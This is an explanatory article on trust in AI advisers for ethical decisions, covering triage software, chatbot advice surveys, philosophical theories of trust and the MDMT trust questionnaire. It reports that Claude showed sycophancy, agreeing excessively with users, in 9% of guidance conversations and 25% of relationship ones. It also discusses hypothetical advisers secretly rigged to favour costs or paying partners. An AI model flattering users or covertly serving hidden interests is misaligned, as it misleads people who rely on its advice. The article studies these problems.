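# Trust between people and AI advisers in ethical decisions: what it is, how it is measured, and how risk assessments treat harm to it

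## How AI systems take part in ethical decisions

An ethical decision is a choice that depends on what is right, fair or owed to someone, so a person can know all the facts and still be unsure what to do. Doctors face such choices when they have fewer beds than patients, and parents do when a promotion would leave them less time with their children. People now take both kinds of question to AI systems, most often to large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends what to do in an ethical decision, or that makes the decision while a human can still veto it.

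### Triage, donated kidneys and everyday dilemmas

DARPA (2022), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme named In the Moment to build and evaluate software that could make hard choices for the military. Its first subject was battlefield triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first when there is not enough treatment for everyone at once. The software company Kitware built one of the systems, and its paper *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how the system works. An LLM rates how strongly each available option reflects some attribute of a decision-maker, such as risk aversion, and writes out reasons for the rating. The software, rather than the LLM, then selects the option whose rating is closest to a target taken from the human it should match. For example, using invented numbers, if the target is 0.8 and the two options rate 0.3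 and 0.7, the software recommends the second.

That target can greatly affect a model's decision. *ALIGN* (2025) presents a system for steering LLM decisions through written instructions. In one of its scenarios, a medic has to choose between an injured thief and the injured person who tried to stop the thief. The baseline model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. Given the same case, a model instructed to give great weight to moral desert, the idea that people merit better or worse treatment for what they have done, treated the other person first and cited that person's "moral merit".

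*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, proposes a way to build human morality into software, with the allocation of donated kidneys as its test case. Programmers can work top-down, by writing moral principles into the program, or bottom-up, by having the program learn from people's judgements about cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a hybrid in several steps that takes into account the errors that ignorance, confusion and bias cause in human moral judgement.

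Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how the bottom-up part is usually done. Researchers show people pairs of possible allocations, ask which is better, and fit a model to the answers. The model is often a weighted sum, which might add a set number of points for each year of life a patient would gain and for each year on the waiting list. But when researchers interviewed people about how they decide, many described using rules with thresholds, which a weighted sum cannot capture. For example, a surgeon might ignore age until a patient passes seventy. A tool that adds up points may predict that surgeon's choices well overall but still be wrong near the threshold.

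Both of these systems came out of research projects, but people already use chatbots for everyday moral questions, even though the chatbots weren't designed for that purpose. Someone might ask whether to report a colleague who is also a friend, or whether to move an ailing parent into a home. The chatbot usually gets only one side of the story. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other party in a quarrel was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of conversations that sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained its next models on relationship scenarios, and the rate for relationship guidance fell by half in Claude Opus 4.7.

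In the same study, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, reduced them to about 639,000 from distinct users, and found that in roughly 6% the user asked what to do in their own life. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Ethics was a separate category, outside the top four. Its share probably understates how many conversations raised moral questions, because the study filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and a question about a promotion can also be about the user's children.

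Surveys of the public give larger numbers. Opinium polled 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, and 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance, with twice that share among Generation Z adults, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those who used LLMs at least weekly, 31% turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. That is about 21% of the whole sample, which matches the Opinium figure, but the sample came from an online panel and 93% of it had used an LLM. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos survey in which only 35% of the British public used one weekly. If 31% of those weekly users sought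 such support, the figure would be nearer 11% of the public. These surveys suggest that roughly one in ten to one in five British adults use chatbots for personal advice of any kind, moral or not.

### Who makes the decision

AI systems vary in how much of a decision they make. With a human in the loop, the system advises and a person decides. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (2024) describes a disaster-relief scenario in which autonomous machines assess large numbers of casualties. The software gives a human operator its predictions and an estimate of how reliable they are, and the operator makes the final medical decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel is also in the loop, because nothing happens until that person acts.

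With a human on the loop, the system decides while a person watches and can veto. The ranking of casualties takes effect unless the medic steps in, so a busy or distracted medic approves it by default. A delegate acts alone. Keswani and colleagues imagine a physician whose hospital requires AI to allocate kidneys on the physician's behalf. The second phase of In the Moment, which began in April 2025, aims at what Kitware calls "human-off-the-loop delegation" and adds cybersecurity to the subjects it covers. One goal is to raise the preference for delegating to software that matches the human's attributes, rather than to a baseline system, from 60% to 85%.

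A person's formal role may not reflect how much influence they have over decisions. A medic with forty casualties who confirms each recommendation within a second or two is formally in the loop, but the software is making most of the decisions. A monitor who has time to study each case and often overrules the software may have more influence than the medic.

A person's attitude to an adviser can differ from what the person does with its advice. Trust is an attitude of accepting vulnerability to another because one expects it to serve one's goals or do right. Reliance is acting on what an adviser says or does, whatever one's attitude to it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make trust in an adviser deserved. A medic under orders to follow the ranking relies on it but may not trust it at all. Usage varies. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) treats trust as a human's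 willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, which is rather close to reliance. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense.

### How ethical decisions differ from diagnosis and forecasting

A radiologist who reads a scan as cancer will often learn from a biopsy whether the reading was right. Ethical decisions can seldom be checked this way, because informed people disagree about what the right answer would have been. Turek, who managed the In the Moment program, described difficult decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree (DARPA, 2023). More information may not settle the disagreement. Two experienced medics can agree on every casualty's vital signs and chances of survival, and still disagree about whether a casualty who is a thief should be treated first.

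Advisers are hard to build and test when people disagree about the right decision. The usual methods of AI development need people to agree on the right outcomes, as Turek pointed out when DARPA announced the programme. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, ran into this problem when they wrote triage scenarios for testing LLMs. Ordinary medical question sets have known answers, but Hu and colleagues instead labelled each possible choice as expressing a high or low level of an attribute. A tester can then check whether a model's choice fits a given set of values, but not whether those values are good.

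Later events also reveal little about whether an ethical decision was right. If a patient who received a kidney dies within a year, the surgeon learns something about predicting survival, but not whether it was fair to pass over the patient who had waited longest. Nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out. There is even less feedback when the adviser is a chatbot. Anthropic's transcripts end when the conversation does, and the company could not tell from them whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

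Someone has to answer for an ethical decision. The family of a patient who was not given a donor organ can ask the surgeon for reasons, lodge a complaint or go to court. Software can print reasons, but punishing it would be pointless, so people still have to determine whether the surgeon, the hospital or the developer is responsible. A wrong weather forecast can also harm people, but a person who loses out in an ethical decision has a claim to a justification even when nobody made a factual mistake.

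Real cases mix factual and ethical questions. Ranking casualties for treatment requires a forecast of who will survive and a judgment about how much survival should count against other considerations. Only the forecast can be checked against what happens, so an adviser's excellent forecasting record is not evidence about its priorities.

Ordinary people seem to make a similar distinction. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose among three imaginary AI systems with equal accuracy. The first could not explain how it reached its output, the second explained itself truthfully but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign, and the third reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A majority picked the third for moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants were most likely to have no preference when the task was forecasting the weather or scheduling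 meetings. The sample is small, and it is hard to say what "equally accurate" means for moral dilemmas where people do not agree on the correct answer.

### Outcome-based and rule-based advice

Suppose that after an explosion a medic has set aside the last five units of blood for a casualty already in surgery, who will die without all five. Five more casualties then arrive, each of whom would survive with one unit and die without it.

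Outcome-based (utilitarian) advice favors the choice with the best total result. Under this approach, the medic should give the blood to the new arrivals, because five people would then live and one would die. Rule-based (deontological) advice is based on duties or rights, whatever the total result. On this view, the medic took on a duty to the patient in surgery, and it is wrong to abandon that patient midway even though more people would survive. Defenders of the utilitarian answer argue that a medic who stayed with the patient would struggle to justify that choice to the families of the other five. Those who favor the deontological answer reply that people would be reluctant to consent to surgery if the medic might leave them partway through to save a larger group.

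The labels apply to the reasons, and either kind of reasoning can lead to the same recommendation. If surgery had not begun, many rule-based advisers would also send the blood to the five, for instance because each casualty has an equal claim and five claims outweigh one. The recipient can therefore infer little about the reasoning from a single piece of advice, unless the two approaches would lead to different recommendations in that case. Not every consideration fits neatly under one of the two labels, either. In the scenarios that Hu and colleagues wrote, utilitarianism is one of six attributes, alongside protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care and moral desert.

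### The artificial moral adviser

Philosophers proposed software for moral advice some years before chatbots were widely used. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from the philosopher Roderick Firth's theory that the right act is the one an ideal observer would approve. Such an observer has all the relevant facts, no stake in the matter, no passions that distort judgement, and consistent views. No human meets that standard, but Giubilini and Savulescu suggested that software might come closer. They call their version quasi-relativistic because the adviser works from its user's own moral commitments. For example, it would advise a user who puts family before income against taking a promotion, but might advise a user with other commitments to accept the same offer.

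This design gives verdicts, while a second, often called Socratic, asks questions and leaves the verdict to the user. Faced with the promotion, it might ask what the user has already promised the children, whether the user would think less of a colleague who took the job, and what would change the answer. The argument for it is that a person who merely obeys good advice does not get better at moral thinking, and will be stuck when the adviser is absent or wrong. One drawback is that questions take time, and a medic with only a minute to decide needs an answer. Questions can also steer the user, since whoever picks them decides which considerations come up, and this influence may be harder to notice than a plain recommendation. A general chatbot can do either within one conversation.

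Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, distinguish an adviser, which supports a person's reasoning without making the decision, from an artificial moral agent, which acts on its own judgement. They also collect objections to such advisers. One is that nobody can write moral knowledge down as a complete set of principles without exceptions, so any adviser that works from principles will meet cases they do not fit. Another is that most designs treat a person's values as fixed, although people often revise them while thinking a problem through. This second objection applies most strongly to advisers that start from the user's commitments. LLMs pose a further difficulty because they can give different judgements, with different reasons, when presented with the same dilemma twice.

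Kim and Ahn's system tries to meet these objections by making the deliberation visible. It forms a first judgement, looks for principles that conflict with it, has several LLMs produce counterarguments, and then gives a revised judgement with reasons. Kim and Ahn ran four versions 500 times each, and the versions that used several models scored higher than the simpler ones on giving reasons and on fit with ethical norms. The system's own models did the scoring, with no human ethicist involved. Kim and Ahn say it is still a hypothesis that the system helps people reason better, and that testing it would require human users.

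## Trust, reliance and whether a machine can be trusted

Anyone who acts on an AI adviser's answer takes a risk, because the answer may be wrong and they often can't check it first. Management scholars, engineers, economists and philosophers have each defined trust under such conditions. Their definitions differ on whether people can trust a machine at all and on what counts as betrayal.

An invented case helps to compare them. A hospital gives its emergency nurses an AI adviser that ranks the waiting patients. The managers tell the nurses that it puts the most urgent first, but at the managers' request, the developer has quietly made it move patients down the list if they are expensive to treat. One night a nurse follows the ranking, and a patient with a costly condition waits three hours and gets much worse. Did anyone betray the nurse, and if so, who?

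### Trust as accepting vulnerability

Management researchers most often use the definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). In this definition, trust is the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be vulnerable to the actions of another, the trustee. The trustor expects the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee.

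This definition distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, which leaves the employee little risk to accept. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. When a boss always punishes whoever reports bad news, employees don't want to report it because they can predict the punishment.

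Mayer and colleagues give three grounds for trust. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a person might trust an accountant with a tax return but not with a difficult client. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means the trustee sticks to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A serious lack of any of these can undermine trust. For example, an employee may hesitate to admit a mistake to a skilled and honest manager who has no particular attachment to them, because the manager might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense.

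The definition applies only if the trustor perceives the trustee as acting with a will of its own. A nurse who sees the adviser as a tool has therefore trusted the managers who installed it. The managers had plenty of ability, but they lacked the integrity the nurse saw in them, because they were following a principle the nurse would have rejected. The definition doesn't mention betrayal, but it is natural to say that the managers betrayed the nurse. If the nurse instead perceived the software as a colleague with intentions, the software would also count as a trustee, even though the nurse was mistaken.

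Whether the nurse had thought about the risk also matters. Mayer and colleagues follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in separating trust, which involves recognising a risk and accepting it, from confidence, in which a person never considers the alternatives. On this view, a nurse who never wondered whether the ranking might be rigged would have been confident rather than trusting.

### Trust as an attitude towards an agent

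Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviews research on why people use automatic systems too much or too little, so its definition of trust has to cover machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system, and the individual doesn't have to believe that it has a will.

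In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose the nurse has seen the adviser catch two heart attacks that the staff had missed. The nurse comes to believe that the adviser is good at its job, and so trusts it and intends to follow its next ranking. The nurse may still not follow it, perhaps because the department is too busy for anyone to open the program. Lee and See therefore distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They warn that researchers who define trust as an intention or a behaviour risk confusing the effects of trust with those of workload or self-confidence.

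People base their trust in automation on what they know of its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. A machine has no goodwill of its own, so asking whether it is benevolent largely means asking what its designers intended.

On this account the nurse overtrusted the adviser, meaning that the nurse's trust exceeded the adviser's ability to help with the nurse's goal of treating the most urgent patients first. The explanation would be the same if a programming error had scrambled the list. Lee and See's definition of purpose also fits the case awkwardly. They define purpose as the degree to which people are using the automation as its designers intended. The hospital was using the adviser exactly as intended, but the managers had lied to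 the nurse about that intention.

### Betrayal and disappointment

The difference between an error and a lie is central to the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. People can rely on one another without trust, for example by counting on someone's habits or on a thief's fear of security guards. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier argues that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, and that only someone who relies on goodwill can be betrayed. She defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to their lack of goodwill.

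Trust and mere reliance often occur together. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust the shopkeeper not to want customers harmed. In Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, trust involves feeling, belief and will, and the feeling is easiest to notice when it is missing, as when someone walks from a friendly neighbourhood into a tense one.

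Baier also asks what the trustor has put in the trustee's care. The trustee usually has some discretion over how to look after it, but that discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the motive was kind.

The nurse had entrusted the patients' safety to the managers, and on Baier's account the managers betrayed that trust, as did anyone at the developer who knew of the scheme. Like the babysitter, the managers could not excuse themselves by saying that they meant well because the savings would keep the hospital open for everyone. The nurse had not given them the patients' safety to trade against the budget. The software betrayed nobody, because it had no goodwill to withhold. Baier allows for unconscious trust, so a nurse who had never thought about the managers could still have trusted them, whereas Mayer and colleagues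 would say that this nurse was only confident.

Experimental economists draw a similar line without appealing to goodwill. They speak of trust when the risk is strategic, because the other party has an incentive to exploit the trustor, and of reliance when the danger is an honest mistake, which is like a lottery (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022, *Capable but Amoral?*). Suppose one adviser produces a harmful ranking on five shifts in a hundred because of random errors, and another does so equally often because managers interfere when money is tight. A nurse who cared only about the odds would have no reason to prefer either, but experiments have found that people do have preferences about the source of a risk even when the odds and the expected outcome are the same.

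Under the economists' definition, the managers exploited the nurse's trust, since they stood to gain and gave in to the temptation. If the developer had instead used past spending as a measure of medical need, without noticing that this would push some patients down the list, the same patient might have waited the same three hours, but that would have been a failure of reliance rather than an exploitation of trust.

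### The argument that nobody can trust a machine

If trust depends on goodwill, it is hard to see how anyone could trust software. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to count on their goodwill or on their honouring an obligation.
2. AI systems have no goodwill and cannot answer for an obligation.
3. So people only rely on AI systems, and do not trust them.

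*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends this argument against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan compares three theories of trust. In the rational theory, trusting someone means predicting what they will do. The affective theory adds that they act out of goodwill, and the normative theory adds that they act because of a commitment to the person who trusts them.

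All three theories require the trustor to have confidence in the trustee, believe the trustee is competent, and be vulnerable to what the trustee does. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these conditions. The affective and normative theories also require that the trustee could betray the trustor and has the right kind of motive, and Ryan thinks AI does not meet these requirements. AI can therefore satisfy only the rational theory, which Ryan says describes reliance rather than trust because it ignores why the trustee acts. On this view, the nurse relied on the adviser and trusted the people responsible for it, and only those people could betray the nurse. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy leads people to see machines as persons and lets companies shift responsibility onto their products.

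C. Thi Nguyen challenges the first premise in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. Most philosophers assume that only agents can be trusted, but Nguyen describes another form of trust, in which a person stops questioning whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope stops worrying about it, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists without questioning them. A climber can also rely on a rope while worrying about it all the way up the cliff, so trust differs from mere reliance even when goodwill isn't involved.

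A defender of the premise can answer that Nguyen has described unthinking reliance, and that the dispute is only about whether to call it trust. This reply has some force, because Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as an additional form of trust, not a replacement for trust in someone's goodwill. But if there are two forms of trust, the premise is true of only one, and the argument shows at most that AI systems are not the kind of thing whose goodwill can be trusted. Ryan's dismissal of the rational theory for ignoring motives has a similar weakness, since it will persuade only those who already think that trust depends on motives.

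The form of trust that Nguyen describes matters in the hospital because a nurse who has stopped questioning the adviser will not notice that patients with expensive conditions keep slipping down the list. This nurse trusted the adviser itself, and the adviser failed. Still, it makes more sense to say that the managers betrayed the nurse by taking advantage of an attitude that keeps people from checking. It would be odd to say that the adviser betrayed anyone, just as a rope that snaps has not wronged the climber. Nguyen would count a nurse who had never considered the risk as a clear case of trust, while Mayer and colleagues would say that this nurse was not trusting at all.

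The second premise, that AI systems have no goodwill and cannot answer for obligations, is better supported. Ryan defended it for narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. An LLM that gives reasons and expresses concern is not a clear counterexample, because the human text it learned from is full of expressions of concern, and it would probably produce them whether or not it had any goodwill. Developers can also make an adviser follow rules, which may satisfy a thin version of integrity, but the normative theory also requires a trustee who can take responsibility for breaking a commitment. Duenser and Douglas (2023) argue in *Who to Trust, How and Why* that an AI system can cause a bad decision but that its developers are ethically responsible for it.

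Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that people only rely on AI. Victims of a confidence trickster trust him even though he has no goodwill towards them, and a person could likewise trust a chatbot by wrongly supposing that it cared. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that machines which appear to people as social others can receive a kind of "quasi-trust". Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced, but in doing so he concedes that people do trust machines. The argument therefore works better as a reason why nobody should trust AI the way they trust a friend.

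Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence that people apply social rules to computers and attribute personalities to them. In one study they cite, participants thought it natural and sensible to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is weak evidence that people trust in an AI's goodwill, because climbers also say they trust their ropes. But it does suggest that people find it meaningful to talk of trusting AI, and a researcher who studied only reliance might miss what they mean.

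### Whom people trust when they follow an AI adviser

Ryan's argument still allows people to trust the humans behind a system. Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust", in which a person relies on the technology and also trusts its supplier. A person can do one without the other. Someone may think a company is greedy and still use its product, because the product has worked well before or because regulations limit what the company can do. An employee may also have to use a system from a developer they distrust.

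*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report mostly by researchers at Google, uses "trust" broadly enough to cover machines. One reason is that people can experience a relationship with an AI system as one of trust even when they know it is not a full moral agent. Another is that people can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or tested it.

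Competence trust is the belief that an assistant has the skills to do what it should. Marketing and fluent but false answers can inflate it. It can also be too low, for instance when a user judges an updated assistant by an older version. Alignment trust is the belief that an assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user, so that the technology fits the user's preferences, interests and values. Some questionnaires make a similar distinction between trust in a system's performance and trust in its morals.

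Alignment trust can go wrong by accident or by the developer's design. Gabriel and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a developer trains a medical assistant on posts from a forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses, and the assistant gives advice that sounds convincing but is unsafe. In the second, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

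The triage adviser is like the holiday assistant. The nurse's competence trust may have been well placed, since the adviser could have been excellent at estimating urgency and cost. But the nurse's alignment trust was misplaced, and the developer and the managers betrayed it together. If the managers had changed the settings without telling the developer, they alone would have betrayed the nurse, who could still blame the developer for selling a triage tool with a hidden cost setting.

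This variation shows why the institution that deploys an adviser needs to be considered separately from the company that builds it. The nurse has probably never met anyone at the developer. Gabriel and colleagues point out that users can hardly judge the motives of individual engineers in a large organisation, and conclude that users' trust in developers is mostly trust in institutions. The nurse is much closer to the hospital, and may assume that it has vetted the software and that its staff share the aim of helping patients. Medicine also has a long tradition of standards for what a good doctor does, while AI developers have less of one and have commercial goals that may conflict with a user's interests.

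Trust in a hospital and trust in its staff may also have different grounds. Lee and See report that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in an organisation depends on how fair and supportive they find it. A nurse could therefore trust the colleague who recommended the AI adviser but doubt the hospital that bought it.

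An institution can also reduce how much trust it needs. If the hospital had published the ranking criteria and let an outside body test them, the nurse would have had evidence, not just the managers' word. Duenser and Douglas note that explanations reduce the need for trust less than this, because the user still has to trust the developer to explain the system accurately.

### Trust as a moral relationship among people

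The accounts so far mostly concern a single trustor and the trustee's qualities. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to a similar approach in policy, where frameworks such as the European Union's treat trustworthiness as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. They regard trust as a moral relationship among people, mediated by AI. Someone who uses an AI system enters indirect relationships with its developers, the organisations that deploy it and the lawmakers who regulate it. All of them owe the user honesty and respect, and a design that encourages users to rely too much on the system can violate that duty.

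Their proposal draws on Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies in which people become persons through their relationships with others. It asks developers to work with communities over long periods, and to record whom they consulted and how they built those people's values into the system. On this view, distrust may be a reasonable response from a community that has experienced surveillance or discrimination, and a certificate of compliance gives the community no reason to change its mind.

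*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 157 people from 25 African countries who had a professional or educational interest in AI. Many described trust with familiar terms such as reliability but gave them a communal sense, and respondents often put communal relations above individual freedoms. Ninety percent had university degrees and most had links to two workshops on trust and AI, so the results are weak evidence about African publics in general. The paper also describes an Afro-communitarian view in which trust is mutual. In this view, the trustor must believe that the trustee will act in the trustor's best interest and try to meet expectations, but does not need to be certain of the trustee's abilities. The trustee is as vulnerable as the trustor, because the relationship sets moral standards for both.

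On the relational account, the managers and the developer betrayed both the nurse and the patients. The patients trusted the nurse to see the most urgent of them first, and the managers led the nurse to let them down unknowingly. This wrong is easy to miss in an account of one user and one adviser. On the relational account, the managers would also be at fault if they had announced a cost rule openly but had not consulted the nurses and patients it affected. Even though nobody would have lied, the managers would have failed to treat the others as people with a say.

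The main difficulty is that the relationships can be very thin. A hospital could meet regularly with its nurses and patients' groups, but it is much less clear what a long-term relationship would be between the developer of a general chatbot and a person who asks it one question about an ailing parent. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* illustrates its principles with cases from healthcare and education, where the communities are fairly easy to identify. There is also a danger that if everyone from engineers to lawmakers is part of the relationship, nobody in particular has to answer for what went wrong.

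### What each account tells a researcher to measure

Studies of AI often use "trust" to mean several things at once. Everett and colleagues advise researchers to say whether they are measuring perceived trustworthiness, trust or trusting behaviour. People sometimes say they trust a system but don't use it, and sometimes say they distrust a system but follow its advice.

In a study based on Mayer and colleagues' definition, nurses would rate the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. They would separately say how willing they would be to let the ranking stand if they had no way to check it. Researchers should also record how readily each nurse trusts people in general, because this affects trust most before the nurse knows anything about the trustee. Each question would have to name the trustee, since a nurse may think well of the software but badly of the managers.

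Lee and See's account also requires measuring the system, because a researcher can judge whether the nurse's trust is too high only by comparing it with how well the adviser serves the nurse's goal. In the hospital case, the developer's test results could be badly misleading. If the developer had scored the adviser against the secret target, the adviser would look excellent and the nurse's high trust would look fully justified.

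Baier's distinction is hard to study before anything goes wrong, because people tend to notice their trust only after someone has damaged it. A researcher could describe the same harm to two groups of nurses, telling one that a software fault caused it and the other that managers had ordered it. If the second group felt betrayed and the first only disappointed, that would suggest the nurses had been counting on the managers' goodwill. Economists would fix the probability of harm, vary whether the harm came from exploitation or chance, and observe what people chose. They often use a trust game, in which one player sends money to a second player, who decides how much to return. Everett and colleagues doubt that this works when the second player is an AI system, because it is unlikely to value money as people do. An experimenter could avoid this problem by having a person profit from whatever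 the AI system keeps.

A researcher who agrees with Ryan would record only reliance on the software, and would ask about trust only in the managers and the developer. One who adopts Gabriel and colleagues' distinctions would need a longer questionnaire, with ratings of competence and alignment for the assistant, its developer and, if it is a separate institution, the hospital.

The most useful evidence of Nguyen's kind of trust is probably how often people check the adviser's advice. A researcher could count how many times nurses open a patient's record before accepting the adviser's ranking, and see whether the number falls over several weeks. It might fall because the nurses are busier, so the study would have to track workload too. A questionnaire could spoil the measurement, because asking nurses whether the adviser is reliable makes them start to question it.

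The relational account needs evidence from more people over a longer time. A researcher would interview patients, managers and developers as well as nurses, and ask who had a say in the ranking criteria and what happened when someone objected. Open-ended questions are useful here because the parties may not mean the same thing by trust. Amugongo and colleagues asked survey respondents to describe briefly what trust meant to them. They note that the words translators use for "trust" in Yoruba and Tswana mean dependability and an expectation that others will behave responsibly, so even a carefully translated rating scale may measure different things in different places.

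## Trust in an adviser's ability and trust in its morals

Performance trust, which some researchers call capacity trust, is trust that an adviser is capable and reliable. Moral trust is trust that it is sincere and ethical. Gabriel and colleagues draw a similar distinction between competence trust and alignment trust. In the hospital case, the nurse's performance trust may have been well placed, but their moral trust was not.

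Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares two hypothetical weapon systems. One finds and hits enemy vehicles every time but never takes account of nearby civilians. The other holds its fire when civilians are close. The second system is more ethical, but a commander who counted only hits would call it less reliable because it hits fewer targets. Wood argues that it is a mistake to rate both on a single scale of trustworthiness, because which one people trust depends on what they expect of it. For example, an army fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would not.

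Ability and morals are harder to separate when the adviser's job is itself ethical. Suppose a triage adviser forecasts survival perfectly but gives no weight to the medic's promise to a patient. One person might call the adviser competent but unethical. Another might call it bad at its job, because weighing promises is part of the job. They agree about what the adviser does but would rate its ability differently on a questionnaire.

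### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes the development of a questionnaire that measures the two kinds of trust separately. Malle and Ullman began with 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness, such as "skilled" and "honest". They asked people whether each was closer to trusting an agent to complete a task or to trusting it not to put them at risk. They expected two groups of words but found four, which they named capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. In a follow-up study, participants sorted 32 words into these four bins, or into a fifth for words that fitted none of them. For the words that best matched each of the four bins, 51% to 88% of participants chose that bin.

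The first version of the MDMT has sixteen items, four in each group. *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about people and robots, lists the reliable items as "reliable", "predictable", "someone you can count on" and "consistent". The capable items are "capable", "skilled", "competent" and "meticulous", and the moral items include "sincere" and "has integrity". People rate how well each item describes the adviser, typically from 0 to 7, or choose "does not fit" if the item makes no sense for that adviser. Malle and Ullman added this option because people may find some questions absurd, such as whether a neural network has ethical integrity.

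The scoring instructions in the HRI Scale Database (2019) tell researchers to treat "does not fit" as a missing answer and to average whatever ratings remain. Suppose that a nurse rates a triage adviser like this:

| Subscale | Ratings | Subscale score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 6, 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 |
| Capable | 7, 6, 6, 5 | 6.0 |
| Ethical | 4, 5, does not fit, does not fit | 4.5 |
| Sincere | 3, does not fit, does not fit, does not fit | 3.0 |

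Performance trust is the average of the eight reliable and capable ratings, which is 6.0. Moral trust is the average of the three moral ratings the nurse gave, (4 + 5 + 3) / 3 = 4.0. Entering the five rejected items as zeros would have lowered moral trust to 1.5. Some researchers also average all the items into an overall score, which here is 60 / 11, or about 5.5. This is above the midpoint of the two scores, 5.0, because the nurse rated eight performance items and only three moral ones.

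Malle and Ullman later revised the questionnaire. They asked 92 people to sort 41 words about trust into two to six bins of their own. About three-quarters used at least four bins, although fewer would have been less work. The most common names participants gave their bins were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring". The second version therefore adds a fifth subscale, for benevolence, and has twenty items in all. This brings it closer to Mayer and colleagues' account, in which benevolence was one of three grounds for trust.

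The evidence for two kinds of trust is better than the evidence for four or five. Ratings of items within each subscale tend to rise and fall together, as they should, but so do the subscales, with correlations often above 0.5. When researchers analyse which ratings go together, they typically find only two groups. Malle and Ullman reply that people may be able to tell the subscales apart even if they seldom rate a given agent very differently on them. In an experiment for Ullman's dissertation, information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence ratings more than its other ratings. In an earlier paper, *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle divided 798 people among 32 conditions to test whether good or bad behaviour of one kind mainly affects the matching subscale, and they also reported evidence of separate components.

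Malle and Ullman built the questionnaire from studies in which people sorted words online. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a measure built this way may not work when people deal with an actual robot. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found no test of validity in the main paper on either version, though they note in *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) that much of the information about the second version's development is in Ullman's dissertation.

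### An experiment with human and AI experts

Tolmeijer and colleagues used the MDMT to compare trust in human and AI advisers on life-and-death decisions. They recruited 428 members of the public online, with an average age of 26, to play drone operators in a computer simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, knowing that the wreckage might kill people on the ground.

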